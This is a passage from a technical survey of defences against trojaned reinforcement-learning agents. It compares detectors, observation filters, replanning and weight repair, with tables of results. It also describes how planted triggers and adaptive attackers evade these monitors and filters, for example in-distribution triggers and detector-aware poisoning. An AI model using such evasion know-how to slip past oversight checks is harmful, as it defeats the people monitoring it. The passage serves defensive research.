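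Suppose a single number x summarises what the agent observes and does at one step, and the kernel is

$$
k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}
$$

With one exact example at x = 0, the posterior variance at x is 1 − k(x, 0)². It is 0 at the example, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The variance depends on where the examples are but not on the values observed there, so it can measure how unfamiliar an input is.

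Guo and Huang collect 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in a clean environment. A recurrent network condenses the observations and actions up to each step into a list of numbers, and the Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's final reward from these lists. PolicyGuard then ignores the predicted reward and uses only the variance. Comparing every new step with four million old ones would take too long, so the model learns a small set of representative points, Z. The score of a step x is

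$$
U(x)=k_{xx}-k_{xZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zx}+k_{xZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\Sigma K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zx}
$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any examples. The second subtracts what the representative points reveal about x, and the third adds back the remaining uncertainty, Σ, about the function at those points.

The Gaussian process also compares whole episodes, but an episode is incomplete during play. PolicyGuard therefore builds pseudo-trajectories, which combine the steps played so far with the remaining steps of a recorded clean episode. At step 8, for example, it keeps the eight real steps and adds step 9 onwards from the clean episode. It repeats this with many clean episodes, computes the variance at step 8 each time, and averages the middle half of the results. Performance dropped noticeably with fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories.

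Guo and Huang offer two theoretical arguments. The first shows that the variance of an ordinary step approaches zero as the number of clean episodes grows, because more examples lie close to it. The second concludes that triggered steps have a higher expected score than clean ones, but it assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the representative points, and a defender would mostly want to know whether that is true.

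The second proof also has a gap, because a more distant point can have a lower variance. With the kernel above and two examples 0.46 apart, a point to one side, 0.55 from both, has a variance of 0.22, but a point in line with them, 0.56 from one and 1.02 from the other, has a variance of only 0.11. The case for PolicyGuard therefore rests on its experiments.

The table gives the AUC for single steps in seven games. STRIP is a defence for image classifiers that alters an input in several ways and flags it if the network stays unusually certain of its output. SHINE used the complete episode, while PolicyGuard used only the steps so far.

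| Game | PolicyGuard | SHINE | STRIP | PolicyGuard, hard-coded trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.879 | 0.861 |
| Breakout | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.904 | 0.878 |
| Space Invaders | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.864 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.766 | 0.781 | – | 0.827 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.895 | 0.789 | – | 0.904 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.802 | – | 0.901 |
| Sumo | 0.881 | 0.816 | – | 0.881 |

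PolicyGuard averages 0.856 for observation triggers and 0.859 for opponent-action triggers. STRIP averages higher on observation triggers (0.900), but it needs the agent's action probabilities and falls to 0.482 on hard-coded trojans. PolicyGuard does at least as well on hard-coded trojans as on learned ones because it models the agent's actions rather than how the network produces them.

Its weakest result is 0.766 for the ants' race, although the true figure is unclear. Guo and Huang report an AUC above 0.85 for the same game in a separate test with triggers of 5 to 20 steps. They also seem to have taken the harmless steps from clean agents rather than from the trojaned agents' normal play. If so, the scores may partly reflect differences between agents.

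Guo and Huang also simulated attackers who knew about the detector. In two contests, the attacker chose planted actions so close to normal ones that their scores matched those of clean steps. The agent didn't learn the trojan until the attacker had poisoned more than 40 per cent of the training data, twice the usual amount. By then the agent's normal play had become much worse, and its triggered steps had high scores again.

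### Sudden changes and slow ones

Yu and colleagues look for drift in the agent's action probabilities. At step t, the drift score is

$$
D_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2
$$

where p is the probability of action k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose a LavaWorld agent moves forward with an average probability of 0.6 and turns left or right with 0.2 each, and all three standard deviations are 0.2. A step with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a drift score of 0.19. A step on which the agent turns left with a probability of 0.96 has a score of 11.8. But a clean agent may also have to turn left at a corner, so a single high score proves little.

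Yu and colleagues judge a whole episode by combining the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores were rare in clean play. This worked less well in two-player contests, where a clean agent's behaviour varies with its opponent's. The trojaned agents' drift scores were less spread out than clean agents'. Yu and colleagues therefore added a measure of how abruptly the scores move between common and rare values from one step to the next. They tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game.

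| Game | AUC, without change measure | AUC, with it | Detected at 1% false alarms, without | Detected, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 | 0.98 | 52% | 92% |
| Sumo | 0.80 | 0.96 | 45% | 88% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 50% | 90% |

In these games, the abruptness of a change was therefore more informative than its size. On its own, the change measure had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93.

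Other changes are too slight to stand out at any single step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, studied such anomalies in general, without trojans. They kept the amount of noise in an agent's observations constant but made each error depend on earlier ones, as a smudge on a camera lens might. A leading detector that checks one transition at a time did little better than guessing in most of these tests. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten steps and scores how unusual they are. It then adds up the scores with a standard method called CUSUM:

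$$
S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A)
$$

Here A_t is the anomaly score at step t and Ā is its average in clean play. The detector raises an alarm when the sum S_t passes a threshold. If Ā is 1 and every triggered step scores 1.5, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and passes a threshold of 2.9 at the sixth step. One ordinary-looking step between triggered steps lowers the sum slightly but doesn't reset it to zero.

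In Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole, DEXTER took 13 to 23 steps on average to detect the correlated observation noise, while the one-transition detector took 79 to 199, even with CUSUM added. For severe changes to the agent's actions or the physics, the one-transition detector took 1 to 3 steps, but DEXTER took at least 50. A defender who doesn't know what kind of change to expect could run both.

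Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in 1 per cent of clean episodes. The real rate may be higher, because the published algorithm keeps the sum from falling below zero in use but not when the defender sets the threshold.

A defender with the value network can also monitor the temporal-difference error, which compares the value of a state with what follows it:

$$
\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)
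$$

*DeepADMR* (2023) uses this error to detect anomalies in network routing, because it should stay small under normal conditions. When a LavaWorld agent with a predicted return of 0.8 steps into the lava, the error is −0.8, but by then the agent is dead. A trojaned value network could produce an earlier warning. If it predicts a return of 2 whenever the trigger is in view, as in the earlier example, the error jumps to about +1.2 as soon as the trigger appears. Attacks that don't inflate the value function would not produce this jump.

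*OIL-AD* (2024) estimates state values from recorded expert behaviour, without rewards or the original value network. Its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.945 for expert agents and 0.745 for anomalous ones. Such estimates could reveal that an agent is heading for a poor outcome, but like those of any value network trained without the attacker's rewards, they would not change in response to the trigger itself.

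### False alarms and delay

At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, a clean run of 1,000 steps contains about ten false alarms. If steps were independent, reducing the chance of any false alarm in the run to 1 per cent would require a rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

Current step-level detectors fall far short of that. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard in Pong and Breakout against the attack from *Adversarial Inception*, which keeps all rewards within their natural range. PolicyGuard flagged about 10 per cent of clean steps and 75 to 80 per cent of triggered ones. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would contain about 20 false alarms.

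The defender can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged steps in a row. The next table shows the effect, assuming that the detector flags 10 per cent of clean steps and 75 per cent of triggered ones, and that all steps are independent. Guo and Huang found that a triggered Atari agent typically needs at least seven consecutive harmful steps to fail, so the last column gives the chance of an alarm within six steps.

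| Flags required in a row | False alarms per 1,000 clean steps | Average steps until alarm | Alarm within six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.3 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.1 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 12.9 | 30% |

Requiring five flags almost eliminates false alarms, but most alarms then come too late. Yu and colleagues, who require five by default, found the same trade-off in Atari games, where a short window led to premature interventions and a long one delayed them too much.

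In practice, successive steps are not independent. An Atari agent typically receives the last four frames together, so most of each observation also appears in the next. If one harmless observation looks strange to the detector, the next few probably will too. Suppose the detector still flags 10 per cent of clean steps, but after one false flag there is an 80 per cent chance of another at the next step. Runs of at least five flags then occur about eight times in 1,000 steps, compared with about once in 100,000 if the steps were independent. Missed detections can cluster in the same way, so a detector with a good average detection rate can miss an entire triggered episode.

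A defender can avoid assuming independence by calibrating on whole episodes. *TMT*, a detector for robots that follow written instructions, takes the highest score from each clean episode and sets one of its thresholds slightly above the 99th percentile of these maxima. It counts a clean episode as a false alarm if the detector goes off even once. This method needs many clean episodes, because with only 100 of them the 99th percentile depends on the one or two with the highest scores.

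Even a low false-alarm rate per episode can burden operators. At a rate of 1 per cent, a robot that completes 200 tasks a day would set off two false alarms daily. If an attacker shows the trigger once a year, operators will have dismissed hundreds of alarms before the real one.

### Alarms after the damage

The value of an alarm depends on how many harmful actions it takes to do damage, and a car on a motorway may need only one. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on only the first four steps after the trigger, to check whether it could react before the agent had taken the typical seven harmful steps in Atari or ten in the contests. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrustVLA* that monitors that check only a robot's outputs may react too late, so they monitor its hidden states instead.

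*TMT* gives the example of a trojan that makes a robot drop a knife. In tests on a trojan that opens the robot's gripper, it detected 74 per cent of triggered runs, with an average delay of 5.7 policy queries. Each query produces several movements, so the delay is longer when counted in movements. The average also excludes runs in which no alarm followed the trigger.

A late alarm can still prevent further harm, because a triggered agent may otherwise keep misbehaving for the rest of the episode. The defender can also use the alarm to decide which recordings to keep. SHINE, for example, needs failed episodes to reconstruct the trigger, and an alarm can help separate suspicious failures from ordinary ones.

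Some monitors are useful mainly for this kind of later investigation. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers a tiny drone that should choose a certain action 10 per cent of the time but chooses it 90 per cent of the time after a malfunction. The drone can't store a full log, so it keeps a running summary of its past that an operator checks occasionally. The summary can reveal the change, but only after the drone has misbehaved for a while.

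### Harmless situations that look suspicious

Most of these detectors learn what is normal from clean runs, so anything those runs didn't contain, such as a new opponent, a different room or an unfamiliar task, may also set off an alarm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may need recalibration after such changes. PolicyGuard's performance also fell sharply when Guo and Huang added enough random noise to the observations.

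*TMT* measured the problem in simulated robots that handle household objects. The detectors were trained on clean runs of all the tasks in one setting, while in the other they were trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones. The trojan responds to a physical object and redirects the robot to the attacker's goal through movements that each look normal. RND and LogpZO are general methods for detecting anomalies.

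| Detector | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Detected, familiar tasks | Detected, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 3.4% | 37.4% | 85.8% | 0.6% |
| LogpZO | 11.6% | 41.4% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| STRIP | 3.0% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 4.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | 22.2% | 50.9% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| *TMT* | 0.6% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 83.4% |

RND and LogpZO flagged harmless new tasks far more often than the attack. STRIP still ranked runs on new tasks well, with an AUC of 0.94, but its threshold was so high that it missed 96 per cent of the triggered runs. In a smaller test on a real robot arm, however, RND detected every triggered run on two new tasks without a false alarm.

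The result for Fu and colleagues' detector contrasts with their own tests of two attacks. In those tests, it raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either attack, and it detected 99.5 per cent of triggered episodes for one and all of them for the other. The detector checks whether the network's uncertainty has become nearly uniform across the image. Both attacks produced that state and made the robot fail outright. The redirected robot keeps behaving purposefully, and its network may never enter that state.

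*TMT*'s lead on new tasks depends on first detecting a triggered run on a familiar task. It uses one network to check the robot's inputs and another to predict how the policy's internal representation changes from layer to layer. It needs the earlier detection to choose which pair of layers to monitor. Until then, only the input check is available, and it detected just 0.6 per cent of the redirected runs on new tasks.

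## Cleaning observations and correcting actions during an episode

After an alarm, the defender must still decide what the agent does next. A defender who cannot change the policy's weights can intervene before or after the policy runs. Sanitisation alters the observation before the policy receives it, so that a trigger loses its effect. Action correction leaves the observation unchanged but can replace the policy's action. For an observation o and policy π, a sanitised agent takes the action π(g(o)), where g is a filter. A corrected agent takes c(o, π(o)), where c either keeps the policy's action or substitutes another.

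In LavaWorld, sanitisation would erase the trigger from the agent's view, so the agent would find the goal as usual. Action correction would block the step into the lava, but the defender would need another way to find a good move.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues designed a filter for triggers that lie outside the normal range of variation. In Breakout, for example, part of the screen never changes in ordinary play, and an attacker can put a white square there.

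The defender first runs the policy in a clean environment and collects n observations, each a list of D numbers. Singular value decomposition then finds D perpendicular directions, u₁ to u_D, ordered by how much the observations vary along them. The defender keeps the first d directions, which span the "safe subspace" E, and replaces every new observation s with its projection:

$$
\text{Proj}_E(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i\cdot s)\,u_i
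$$

This formula assumes that the average observation is zero. If it isn't, the defender subtracts the average first and adds it back afterwards.

Suppose each observation is a pair of numbers, and the clean observations are (2, 1), (4, 2), (−2, −1) and (−4, −2). They lie on a line, so one direction, (2, 1)/√5, captures all their variation. The projection of (x, y) onto this line is ((4x + 2y)/5, (2x + y)/5). The table shows what happens when the true observation is (2, 1).

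| Trigger added | Observation received | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (0, 5) | (2, 6) | (4, 2) |

The trigger (−1, 2) is perpendicular to the line, so the projection removes it completely. The trigger (2, 1) runs along the line, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The trigger (0, 5) is mostly perpendicular, but the part along the line remains and turns the observation into a different one that also looks normal.

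Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two games. In Boxing, the agent reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger was a value of 255 in a byte that is always zero in clean play. In Breakout, each observation has 28,224 pixel values from four frames, and the trigger was a six-by-six square. With enough clean observations, the sanitised agents regained their normal performance in both games even when the trigger was present.

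The filter kept 24 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout, including every direction with more than negligible variation. It therefore removed little except what never changes in clean play. The Breakout filter needs at least 20,000 observations, because n observations span at most n directions. Bharti and colleagues used up to 36,864, each from a separate episode, but found that about twice as many correlated observations also worked.

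### What the theorem guarantees

Let V* be the best possible return in the clean task and V_san the sanitised policy's return when the attacker shows the trigger. Bharti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$
V^*-V_{\text{san}}\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon
$$

if the number of clean observations satisfies

$$
n\;\ge\;\frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\lambda_1^2}{(\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1})^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\Big(D+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)
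$$

λ_i is the variance of clean observations along direction i. L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change with the observation, B limits the average size of triggered observations, K describes how often clean observations take extreme values, and C is a constant. The square-root term comes from discarding some ordinary variation, and more data cannot reduce it. The second term, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace with a limited sample.

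The theorem assumes that the trojaned policy is optimal in clean play and that the trigger f lies entirely outside the safe subspace. The second assumption means that Proj_E(s + f) = Proj_E(s), so the policy receives the same input with or without the trigger. The trigger can otherwise take any form and can even depend on earlier states.

The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. For Breakout with ε = 1, the term D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) alone is 2.8 trillion. So the evidence that tens of thousands of observations are enough comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

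The theorem also assumes that the defender knows the right value of d. In the experiments, performance fell when the filter kept too few directions, because it lost useful information, and when it kept too many, because the trigger could get through.

### Triggers inside the safe subspace

An in-distribution trigger can violate the assumption that the trigger lies outside the subspace. Vyas and colleagues trained a Breakout agent whose trigger was a missing tile in the wall at the top of the screen. The gap looks plausible, although the game's mechanics prevent that particular one from occurring. The filter removed an ordinary white square but not the missing tile, and the agent's performance did not recover. Using more clean observations or changing the number of directions made little difference.

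The filter fails because tiles disappear during ordinary play, so the safe subspace has to include variation in those pixels, and it also includes combinations of tiles that never occur. Suppose the ball can reach an upper tile only after removing the lower one. If 1 means a tile is present and 0 means it is missing, with the lower tile listed first, clean play produces (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The pattern (1, 0) never occurs, but it equals (1, 1) − (0, 1). A subspace contains all sums and differences of its members, so the projection leaves this pattern unchanged.

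Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how the filter's success depends on the position of the trigger. They tested a controller for a mobile network, using recorded data. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, at 20 points in time, and the filter keeps 20 of the 160 directions. For a trigger Δ, they define the fraction outside the safe subspace as

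$$
\eta=\frac{\lVert\Delta-\text{Proj}_E(\Delta)\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}
$$

The trigger (0, 5) in the earlier example has an η of 0.89. Uddin and colleagues first built triggers with an η of 1, and the filter restored all the lost return for four different attacks. This result mostly confirms the algebra, since these triggers had no part that could survive the filter. They then let the triggers alter the measurements freely. The table shows how much of the lost return each defence recovered.

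| Attack | η | Projection | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadRL* | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| *SleeperNets* | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| *Adversarial Inception* | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| *TrojDRL* | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct clean observations. Unlike a projection, it can learn that two measurements that are each normal are abnormal in combination. Its success suggests that sanitisation can work on triggers inside the safe subspace, but nobody has shown that it would restore a missing tile in Breakout.

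The network task is also an easy test for a filter. The controller has only two actions, one always right and the other always harmful. A filter that destroyed most of the useful information could still get a perfect score if the controller chose the right action by default. This may explain why eight clean observations were enough to remove the triggers with an η of 1.

The success against *BadRL* also depends on the trigger. Sanitisation had failed against the trigger that Cui and colleagues designed for *BadRL*, but the trigger Uddin and colleagues used was a small patch of altered measurements that lay almost entirely outside the subspace.

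A defender cannot calculate η without knowing the trigger. The calibration data must also be clean. When one in ten calibration observations contained the freely chosen trigger, recovery from the *BadRL* attack fell from 99.9 per cent to zero, because the trigger had become part of the "safe" subspace.

### Conflicting reports on ordinary performance

The projection changes every observation, so it can harm an agent even when no trigger is present. *BIRD* reports a large loss in four Atari games.

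| Game | No trigger, unfiltered | No trigger, filtered | Trigger, unfiltered | Trigger, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 142 | 8.0 | 140 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 238 | 19 | 325 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 4,941 | 150 | 6,180 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 932 | 146 | 853 |

The filtered agents kept only 37 to 54 per cent of their clean scores. They scored about the same with and without the trigger, allowing for the spread between agents. The filter seems to have blocked most of the trigger's effect but damaged ordinary play. Chen and colleagues suspect that the filter sometimes alters clean observations.

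In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues found a much smaller loss. The clean Breakout score fell 6 per cent, from 22.93 to 21.46, and the Pong score fell from 1.000 to 0.973.

Game length may explain part of the difference. *BIRD* reports averages over 1,000 games, with Breakout scores near 300. *Plan2Cleanse* stopped Breakout after 550 steps and Pong after the first point, which leaves less time for small errors to accumulate. If the filter caused a fatal mistake on one step in 5,000, it would ruin about 10 per cent of 550-step games but 63 per cent of 5,000-step games.

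The *Plan2Cleanse* table also gives identical averages and standard deviations with and without the trigger for both the projection filter and *BIRD*. The filter's scores could match if it removes the trigger completely and the games use the same random seeds, because each game would then be the same with or without the trigger. *BIRD* retrains the policy but lets it see the trigger, so its scores would match only if the trigger never affected the outcome of a game. Alternatively, the table may show a single evaluation twice, in which case the filter's 6 per cent loss may not measure clean play.

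Two other results suggest that the loss in *BIRD* is avoidable, at least in Breakout. Bharti and colleagues' filtered agent matched its clean score, and when Vyas and colleagues reran the method on a simple trigger, the agent did better than in clean play. Both used tens of thousands of clean observations, whereas *Plan2Cleanse* allowed the filter 12,000. The evidence for the other three games comes only from *BIRD*. A buyer can check for this loss without knowing the trigger by running the filtered agent in the clean environment before deployment.

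Computing time may be a bigger obstacle. The initial decomposition takes time proportional to D³, and each projection takes time proportional to D². For a Breakout observation, D² is about 800 million. Vyas and colleagues report that the method ran for several days, longer than it took to train the agent. For the network controller's 160 measurements, the computing time is negligible.

### Acting on a predicted state

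A filter can alter only the observations that are inconsistent with what came before. *Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) trains a network T to predict the current state from the previous state and action. If the distance between the prediction ŝ_t and the received state s_t exceeds a threshold h, the agent acts on ŝ_t instead of s_t.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to lead the agent to the right action. Chen and colleagues therefore train T to minimise

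$$
\lVert s_t-\hat s_t\rVert+\lVert a_t-\pi(\hat s_t)\rVert,\qquad \hat s_t=T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})
$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted state, and the second measures the resulting error in the action. In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the second term made the predicted states less accurate but brought the actions closer to the correct ones. For an agent trained for 500,000 steps, the average state error rose from 0.17 to 0.31, while the action error fell from 0.35 to 0.08.

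Chen and colleagues trained the predictor on 50,000 clean steps. They then attacked the robot on one step or two consecutive steps in every 20. The table gives the robot's average return at two stages of training.

| Training steps | Attack | No attack | Attack, no defence | Predictor trained on states | Predictor trained on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | One step | 1,523 | 1,247 | 1,526 | 1,516 |
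| 500,000 | Two steps | 1,523 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| 800,000 | One step | 2,994 | 998 | 2,214 | 3,113 |
| 800,000 | Two steps | 2,994 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

The paper's abstract reports an average loss of 1.41 per cent. The average includes a 12 per cent loss in the hardest case for the younger agent and small gains for the older one.

Triggers that last longer are harder to defend against because the defence has to predict each state from its own previous prediction. Suppose each prediction multiplies the existing error by 1.5 and adds 0.1. The error is 0.1 after one step, 0.25 after two and about 11 after ten. Once the error exceeds h, the defence will reject even genuine observations, including those that arrive after the trigger has gone. Chen and colleagues tested no attack longer than two steps, but the trigger in an Atari attack can stay on the screen for the whole game.

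A real but unexpected event can also look like an attack. If a child runs in front of a delivery robot, the new observation will differ sharply from the prediction, and the robot may act as if the path were still clear. The published scores for the defended robot all come from episodes with an attack, so they don't measure how often the defence would intervene wrongly in ordinary use.

The method also assumes that the trigger exists only in the agent's observations. A trigger such as an opponent's movement or an arrangement of lava squares is part of the real environment, so removing it from the observation would remove information the agent may need. If such a trigger stayed in place, an accurate predictor would include it in the next state, and the defence would not detect it.

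### Replanning when an opponent shows the trigger

The defender can let the agent see the real opponent and correct the agent's response. Plan2Cleanse does this using the triggers found by its tree search. The defender marks the regions of opponent actions around confirmed triggers as dangerous, as well as the regions a few steps earlier. During a game, the agent acts normally until the opponent's action falls in a dangerous region.

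The defence then simulates several hundred short futures from the current state. One starts with the agent's own action, and the others start with slightly altered versions of it. After a few altered steps, each simulation follows the original policy to the end of the planning period. The defence adds up the rewards in each simulation and takes the first action of the one with the highest total. For example, if the agent's own action leads to a fall and a total reward of 1, while an altered action keeps the agent upright for a total of 4, the agent uses the altered action.

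The defence always includes the agent's own action among the candidates and changes it only when the simulator predicts a better result. The other candidates are close to that action, so if the planted action is far from any good move, they may not include one. The simulations rely partly on the trojaned policy and last only four or five steps, while Guo and colleagues had found that the damage from some planted policies becomes clear only after about 40.

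The trigger still reaches the policy's memory, so the planted behaviour may continue after the opponent's actions have left the dangerous regions. If it does, the defence has returned control to the policy too early.

Chen and colleagues compared win rates in Run to Goal while the opponent showed the trigger.

| Agent | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean agent | 47.0% | – |
| Trojaned, no defence | 34.7% | – |
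| Trojaned, retrained by PolicyCleanse | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| Trojaned, Plan2Cleanse | 53.3% | 31.3% |

In Humanoid, replanning raised the win rate by almost 19 points, putting it above the clean agent's. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the trojan, because a planner with a simulator could help a clean agent too. A fair comparison would give the clean agent the same planner.

The lead over the clean agent could also be due to chance. All six win rates end in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of three whole percentages would, which suggests about 300 games per agent. With 300 games each, the 6.3-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors, while the improvement over the undefended agent is almost five standard errors.

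In Ant, retraining with PolicyCleanse worked better than replanning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to subtler trigger effects in a fast-moving task. But unlike replanning, retraining requires access to the agent's weights.

Replanning restored most of the performance of the simulated mobile network. The average data rate with a clean controller was 12.1 gigabytes per second. With the defence active, the trojaned controller stayed above 11.5, even for trojans that responded only sometimes or rarely. PolicyCleanse recovered less, and the gap was larger for the less responsive trojans.

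### The cost of replanning

Each correction in Humanoid or Ant takes about 2,000 simulated steps (500 simulations of four steps each). The paper's appendix lists a planning period of five steps, which would make the total 2,500. At 10,000 simulated steps per second, 2,000 steps take 0.2 seconds, too slow for a robot that has to adjust its balance many times a second. If all ten steps of a Humanoid trigger fell in dangerous regions, the defence would need 20,000 simulated steps.

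The network controller needs only about 50 simulated steps, and Chen and colleagues measured an average delay of 26 milliseconds. They say this is well within the time limit for such controllers, which ranges from 10 milliseconds to 1 second, but it would be too slow for a controller with a limit near 10 milliseconds.

In Atari games, Plan2Cleanse locates the part of the screen that contains the trigger, then replans when the trigger appears. It performed similarly to the projection filter and *BIRD*.

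| Defence, trigger present | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 16.25 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.037 | 6.45 |
| *BIRD* | 0.960 | 19.90 |
| Projection filter | 0.973 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 20.50 |

A Pong game ended after one point, so a score of 0.950 means the agent won 97.5 per cent of the points. Without the trigger, Plan2Cleanse never intervened, and the agent kept its clean scores of 1.000 in Pong and 22.93 in Breakout. The trigger appeared on only 25 per cent of steps in Pong and 20 per cent in Breakout, so these tests were milder than those in *BIRD*, where the trigger was always present.

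Larger patches were harder to counter. In Pong, Plan2Cleanse scored 0.993 against a three-by-three square but 0.753 against a five-by-five one. Each correction took 600 to 1,000 simulated steps. If the patch's location is known, a defender could avoid this simulation by painting over that part of the screen in every frame, as long as the agent doesn't need to see what is underneath.

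## Removing a trojan from the weights

Filters and planners leave the trojan in the network, so the defender has to run them for as long as the agent is in use. A defender with access to the weights can try to erase the planted behaviour instead.

### Two tests of a repair

Let π̃ be the trojaned policy and π̂ the repaired one. As before, E is the clean task and E′ is the same task with the attacker's trigger present. A successful repair satisfies

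$$
J(\hat\pi,E')\approx J(\tilde\pi,E)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\hat\pi,E)\approx J(\tilde\pi,E).
$$

The repaired agent has to behave normally under the true trigger, and its clean return has to stay the same. A LavaWorld agent that never moves avoids the lava but never reaches the goal.

Reese and colleagues combine the two tests into one score for image classifiers, called fidelity:

$$
\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}
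$$

A is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds, and C is the accuracy on clean inputs. If a repair reduces A from 100 to 10 per cent and C from 95 to 90 per cent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947 = 0.85. Repairs that differ in important ways can get the same score. A repair that eliminates the trojan but halves the accuracy gets 0.5, and so does one that preserves accuracy but leaves the attack working half the time.

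A defender can test how well the repaired agent performs in a clean environment, but needs the true trigger to test whether the trojan still works. Researchers have that trigger only because they planted it themselves. A defender has at best a reconstructed trigger, and the repair usually trains the agent on that same trigger, so the agent may pass the test and still respond to the true one.

To check the repair, the defender could keep some candidate triggers out of the retraining and use them only for testing, or search the repaired agent for new ones. Both checks are useful, but candidates from one search may all differ from the true trigger in the same way.

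### Further training in the clean environment

The simplest repair is to keep training the agent in a clean environment under the true rewards. *BIRD* (Chen and colleagues) tested this on all nine of its attack scenarios, with almost no effect. The Breakout score under the trigger rose from 8.0 to 10.6, compared with a clean score of 298. In the ants' race, the share of games won under the trigger fell from 22.5 to 21.5 per cent.

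The first trojaned LavaWorld agent from the earlier example of sensitivities shows why. Its score for moving forward has the form

$$
z=2+aL+bLT
$$

where L is 1 if lava is directly ahead, T is 1 if the trigger is present, a is −5 and b is 6. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, and the gradient of z with respect to b is LT. Without the trigger, LT is always 0, so clean training never changes b.

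Clean training can still change a. If a fell to −12, the triggered score would be −4 and the trojan would stop working. But the agent already avoids lava in clean episodes, so more clean training would probably do little to strengthen that aversion. The weights of a real network affect many behaviours at once, so clean training may weaken a trojan, but only by accident.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a more general condition for erasing a trojan completely. The unlearning task must be aligned with the trojan task and orthogonal to the clean task, meaning that it should change what the trojan depends on without changing what normal behaviour depends on. Clean training is not aligned with the trojan task.

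The results do not all agree. Guo and colleagues used a fine-tuning repair from *BACKDOORL* as their baseline, and it considerably raised the trojaned agents' win rates in the ants' race and You Shall Not Pass. In *BIRD*, clean training barely helped in the same two games. The two groups may have trained the agents for different lengths of time or against different opponents.

### Retraining on an imperfect copy of the trigger

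A defender who has restored a trigger from the value function can add it to the agent's observations and retrain under the true rewards. The planted action now lowers the agent's reward, so the agent learns to stop taking it. Chen and colleagues found that this worked for the restored trigger but often left the agent vulnerable to the real one. They also tried adding random noise to the restored trigger during retraining. The agent unlearned the real trigger only when the restored one was very similar to it.

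Suppose the real trigger has a feature p, and the restored trigger has p plus a stray feature r. In front of lava, the agent's score for moving forward is −3 + 6p + 0r. Retraining on the restored trigger, where both features are present, must lower the score from 3 to −3. The two weights have the same gradient, so each falls by 3, and the score becomes −3 + 3p − 3r. The agent now ignores the restored trigger, but the real trigger, which lacks r, still raises the score from −3 to 0, half its original effect.

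### How BIRD resets neurons

*BIRD* tries to break the link between trigger and action before retraining. The defender runs the policy on observations that contain the restored trigger, records how active each neuron is, and sets the weights of the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero. In the example, this would remove the neuron that responds to p, so the real trigger would lose its effect too.

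Chen and colleagues justify this step by showing that the real and restored triggers strongly activate many of the same neurons. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a neuron that is very active on every observation would count as shared even if neither trigger affected it. Comparing each neuron's activity with and without the trigger would be more informative.

Resetting neurons can damage normal play, so the defender then retrains the whole network:

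$$
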